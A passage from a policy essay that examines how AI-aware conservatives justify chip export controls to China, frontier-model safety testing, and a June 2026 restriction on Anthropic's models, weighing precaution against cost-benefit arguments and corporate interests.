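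They have an especially good case on children. Parents have already sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, so a rule on chatbots for minors responds to alleged harm that has already occurred. Anyone who insists on evidence of harm should find that rule easier to accept than a chip ban based on what China may do in 2030. According to Wiblin, Ball has noted that many technical fixes for such cases would also help prevent the misuse of AI for biological weapons.

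A ban on superintelligence is harder to defend. If China kept developing it, an American ban would create dangers of its own, which is Sunstein's objection. The statement Bannon signed does not address that problem.

Safety advocates mostly want something between these positions. In June Amodei published an essay on AI policy alongside a legislative proposal for testing frontier models. He would write the government's power to block a model into statute, which makes his proposal more precautionary than anything Thierer would accept, but it does better than the June letter on public criteria.

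AGI-aware conservatives cannot adopt either Thierer's standard or Bannon's. They need a reason to treat China differently from American labs, and they have offered several.

### Defense as a task of even a small state

The oldest reason is that even the most limited view of government's role includes defense. Adam Smith opposed most restrictions on trade, but he approved of the laws that reserved much of England's shipping for English vessels because they kept the navy supplied with sailors. He wrote that defense "is of much more importance than opulence". A conservative who would leave food prices to the market can therefore support restricting chip sales and still be consistent with Smith.

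This argument establishes who should deal with a foreign threat, but not how much evidence they need before acting. Stern and Wiener observed that American officials had criticized precaution when Europeans applied it to beef hormones and genetically modified food, while the Bush administration made "precisely the precautionary case" for its counterterrorism measures and for using force in Afghanistan and Iraq. A Cato Institute essay accused right-wing hawks of following their own precautionary principle, under which any threat to national security, however remote, justifies preventive action, whatever the cost. After the invasion of Iraq, American forces found no stockpiles of the weapons that had been the main reason for it.

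The comparison with Iraq can be misleading, since refusing to sell a chip costs far less than an invasion and is easier to reverse. But the libertarians are right about the principle. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, Sunstein (2005) listed homeland security and war among the precautionary principle's possible applications and recommended weighing costs against benefits instead. Defense can justify government action against China, but officials still need to show that the benefits of a particular action justify its costs.

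### Restraining rivals and restraining citizens

Another reason is that controls aimed at a rival differ from controls on citizens. The American government owes its own people liberty and due process, but it has no duty to supply a Chinese company with chips. A conservative can think it wrong to stop an American from publishing a model but acceptable to refuse a license for a sale to a buyer linked to the Chinese military.

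The objection is that the controls restrain American companies. Nvidia needs the license, even though officials are worried about its customer. Controls also tend to spread from rivals to everyone else, as they did under the AI diffusion rule. When the rule was issued in January 2025, Ball (2025) called it "a case study in how rules beget more rules", whatever its merits. Trump later repealed it, which is some evidence that governments can also cut controls back.

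With models, the distinction almost disappears. A chipmaker can refuse individual orders, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so a rule about foreigners shut out everyone. The June letter's restrictions on foreigners also covered allies as well as rivals. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed out that the letter made Anthropic cut off allied governments, although Trump had just ruled that no company should be able to do that to the United States.

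Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, expected this to change what foreign customers buy. They can build on American models, which they might lose at any time, or on domestic and open models, largely Chinese, which are a step behind. Some may prefer the weaker models, which would undercut the administration's goal of having the rest of the world use American AI.

The cost to American labs can also be large. In a June essay that Willison (2026) excerpted, Ball explained that labs recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors match it. Suppose a new model earns $200 million a week above its running costs for 20 weeks, or $4 billion in all. An 18-day shutdown in that period would cost the lab about $514 million, or 13 percent of the total. If every lab had to wait equally long, each would lose less to the others, but all would still lose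 ground to Chinese open models, which face no American review.

The argument from rivalry therefore holds for restrictions on sales to Chinese buyers, which target those buyers and restrain Nvidia only as a side effect, but it does not hold for the June letter, which deprived Americans of a product they were lawfully using.

### Specific threats and forecasts

Ball draws the line between threats that people can define, such as engineered diseases, and those they cannot. While working in the White House, he helped revise the rules that require makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. He told 80,000 Hours that such screening is not perfect. If companies check every order longer than 50 DNA letters, for example, a criminal can order pieces of 49 and join them. So he would add other defenses, such as intelligence work and monitoring for new diseases. Three independent defenses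 that each miss one attack in five would together miss one in 125. He warned that trying to stop every attack would require massive intrusion into private life.

This is precautionary, since nobody has yet caused a pandemic this way, but the mechanism is known and the burden is modest. Ball is also consistent about the vaguer dangers. He worries that AI may do nearly all intellectual work and leave most people with little economic role, but he proposes no rule against that because he doesn't know what it should be.

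Chip controls fit this standard less well. Officials can partly define the threat, because Chinese labs are short of chips and some chip buyers have links to the Chinese military. But whether the controls leave the US better off depends on when AGI arrives and how fast Huawei improves, and nobody knows either. This is why critics call chip controls precaution about China, and they are right. For Blackwell chips, the controls even take the strong form of precaution, because the exporter has to overcome a presumption of denial.

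Sunstein's objection applies here too. Selling the chips might help China reach AGI first, but refusing might speed up Huawei's progress, so a rule to avoid every serious risk would forbid both. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), a free-market critique, cites research on a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China. The rule reduced Chinese imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but it also led the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents. Stout concludes that such controls delay China at best, and that their value depends on competing forecasts about AI and about China's ability to make substitutes.

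A hawk who expects AGI in 2029 can accept all of this, because he wants to gain time. He can also argue that a mistaken ban is easier to correct than mistaken sales, since Nvidia can start selling again but nobody can recall a million chips from Chinese data centers. Stout answers that the greater long-term risk is a world that adopts Chinese chips and software, which would also be hard to undo. The hawks have the better argument if AGI is expected soon, and Stout does if it is expected much later. China's current chip shortage slightly favors the hawks, since Huawei can already sell everything it makes.

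But a hawk who reasons this way can no longer dismiss safety rules just because the harms they target are unproven. Suppose he accepts a ban that costs American companies $10 billion because he thinks it lowers the chance of a $5 trillion national loss by one percentage point, an expected benefit of $50 billion. A test of frontier models that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of an equally large catastrophe by a tenth of a point has an expected benefit of $5 billion, so by his own method he should support it. He can still reply that the test would not work, that it would do further harm through regulatory capture and path dependency, or that the catastrophe is much less likely than he has been told. These are fair replies, but they depend on evidence, so he has to argue each one.

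Officials also know too little, which was Ball's complaint about those who judged Fable 5. In Hyperdimensional, he followed Gillian Hadfield in arguing that voters should decide how much catastrophic risk to tolerate and experts should determine whether a particular model exceeds that level. The same division applies to chips. How much risk to run with China is a political choice, but whether a million H200s would mainly hurt Huawei or help Chinese labs is a technical question, and holding a security post does not help anyone answer it.

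Officials who regulate chips have one advantage, because anyone can work out a chip's score from its published specifications, while judging a gap in a model's safeguards takes expert testing. Conservatives who doubt that regulators can foresee the future should still extend some of that doubt to the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. Officials cannot learn from classified information when AGI will arrive, even if they may learn from it what a Chinese general wants.

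### Whether modest rules prevent harsh ones

AGI-aware conservatives also defend limited rules as a way to reduce the risk of a hasty and severe response to the first frightening incident. Events in June 2026 seem to support this argument. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials resort to blunt measures because the United States has no trusted process for evaluating the risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem.

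Opponents reply that modest rules grow into stricter ones. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed a modest rule with a disclaimer against licensing, but the disclaimer did not prevent stricter controls. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* complained that an administration that began with a light touch now treats heavy-handed controls as "its standard playbook". David Sacks had feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing, and he was largely right.

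Both sides describe the same gap in the law, since Trump's disclaimer left officials' export powers in place. A modest rule works as insurance only if it also rules out harsher alternatives, as the FRONTIER Act would do for restrictions based on catastrophic risk. Out of Control, which opposes licensing, also asked Congress for a law with clear standards and transparent procedures, run by civilian officials. The supporters of modest rules therefore have the better argument, provided the rules bind the government as well as the labs, but the opponents' fear is justified if the rules bind only the labs.

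### Whether interests explain the pattern better

A cynic could explain most of these positions by commercial interest rather than principle. An American frontier lab would like the government to protect its secrets, speed up its access to power, keep chips from its Chinese competitors and impose only those rules it already follows. AGI-aware conservatives support nearly the same measures. OpenAI and Anthropic give money to the Foundation for American Innovation, and Ball works for OpenAI. Nvidia defends free trade in chips and makes its money by selling them.

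Ball's view of open-weight models looks like a good example. He entered AI policy to defend them. In July 2026, in his first weeks at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He thinks they discourage investment in frontier models, and he predicted that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Stout answered that private companies have long supported free software. Linux, for instance, copied much of what Windows did and became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing. He also argued that customers will keep paying for frontier models that are really better, and that if they stop, this is competition rather than communism.

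Stout has the stronger economic argument, though Linux never had to recover billions of dollars in training costs. But Ball had his doubts before he took his new job, which may have made him more emphatic. In the interview he recorded in September 2025, he said he struggled to imagine a business model for training a $10 billion model and giving it away.

Cases where principle and interest conflict are the best way to tell them apart. Hammond's 2023 plan would have barred the labs from carrying out their largest training runs on their own premises, which no lab wanted. Ball defended Anthropic against the Pentagon and kept criticizing the restrictions on Anthropic's models after agreeing to join its chief rival. Sacks did less well on this test. In May he opposed voluntary testing for every lab, and in June he defended a compulsory order against a company he disliked.

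The free-market critics were the most consistent. Many of them blamed Anthropic for frightening Washington. Thierer conceded that the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" by inviting controls on frontier models, and Out of Control accused it of whipping up a panic. Many people on social media enjoyed seeing Anthropic punished, but Out of Control called the order "nothing to celebrate" and "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem".

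Corporate interests better explain which measures succeed. Help for labs and data centers met little organized resistance from the industry and moved quickly. The GAIN AI Act, which threatened Nvidia's sales, passed the Senate and then died in negotiations. A conservative's views about the state and AI can be consistent, but Washington may still adopt only the parts that a large company wants.
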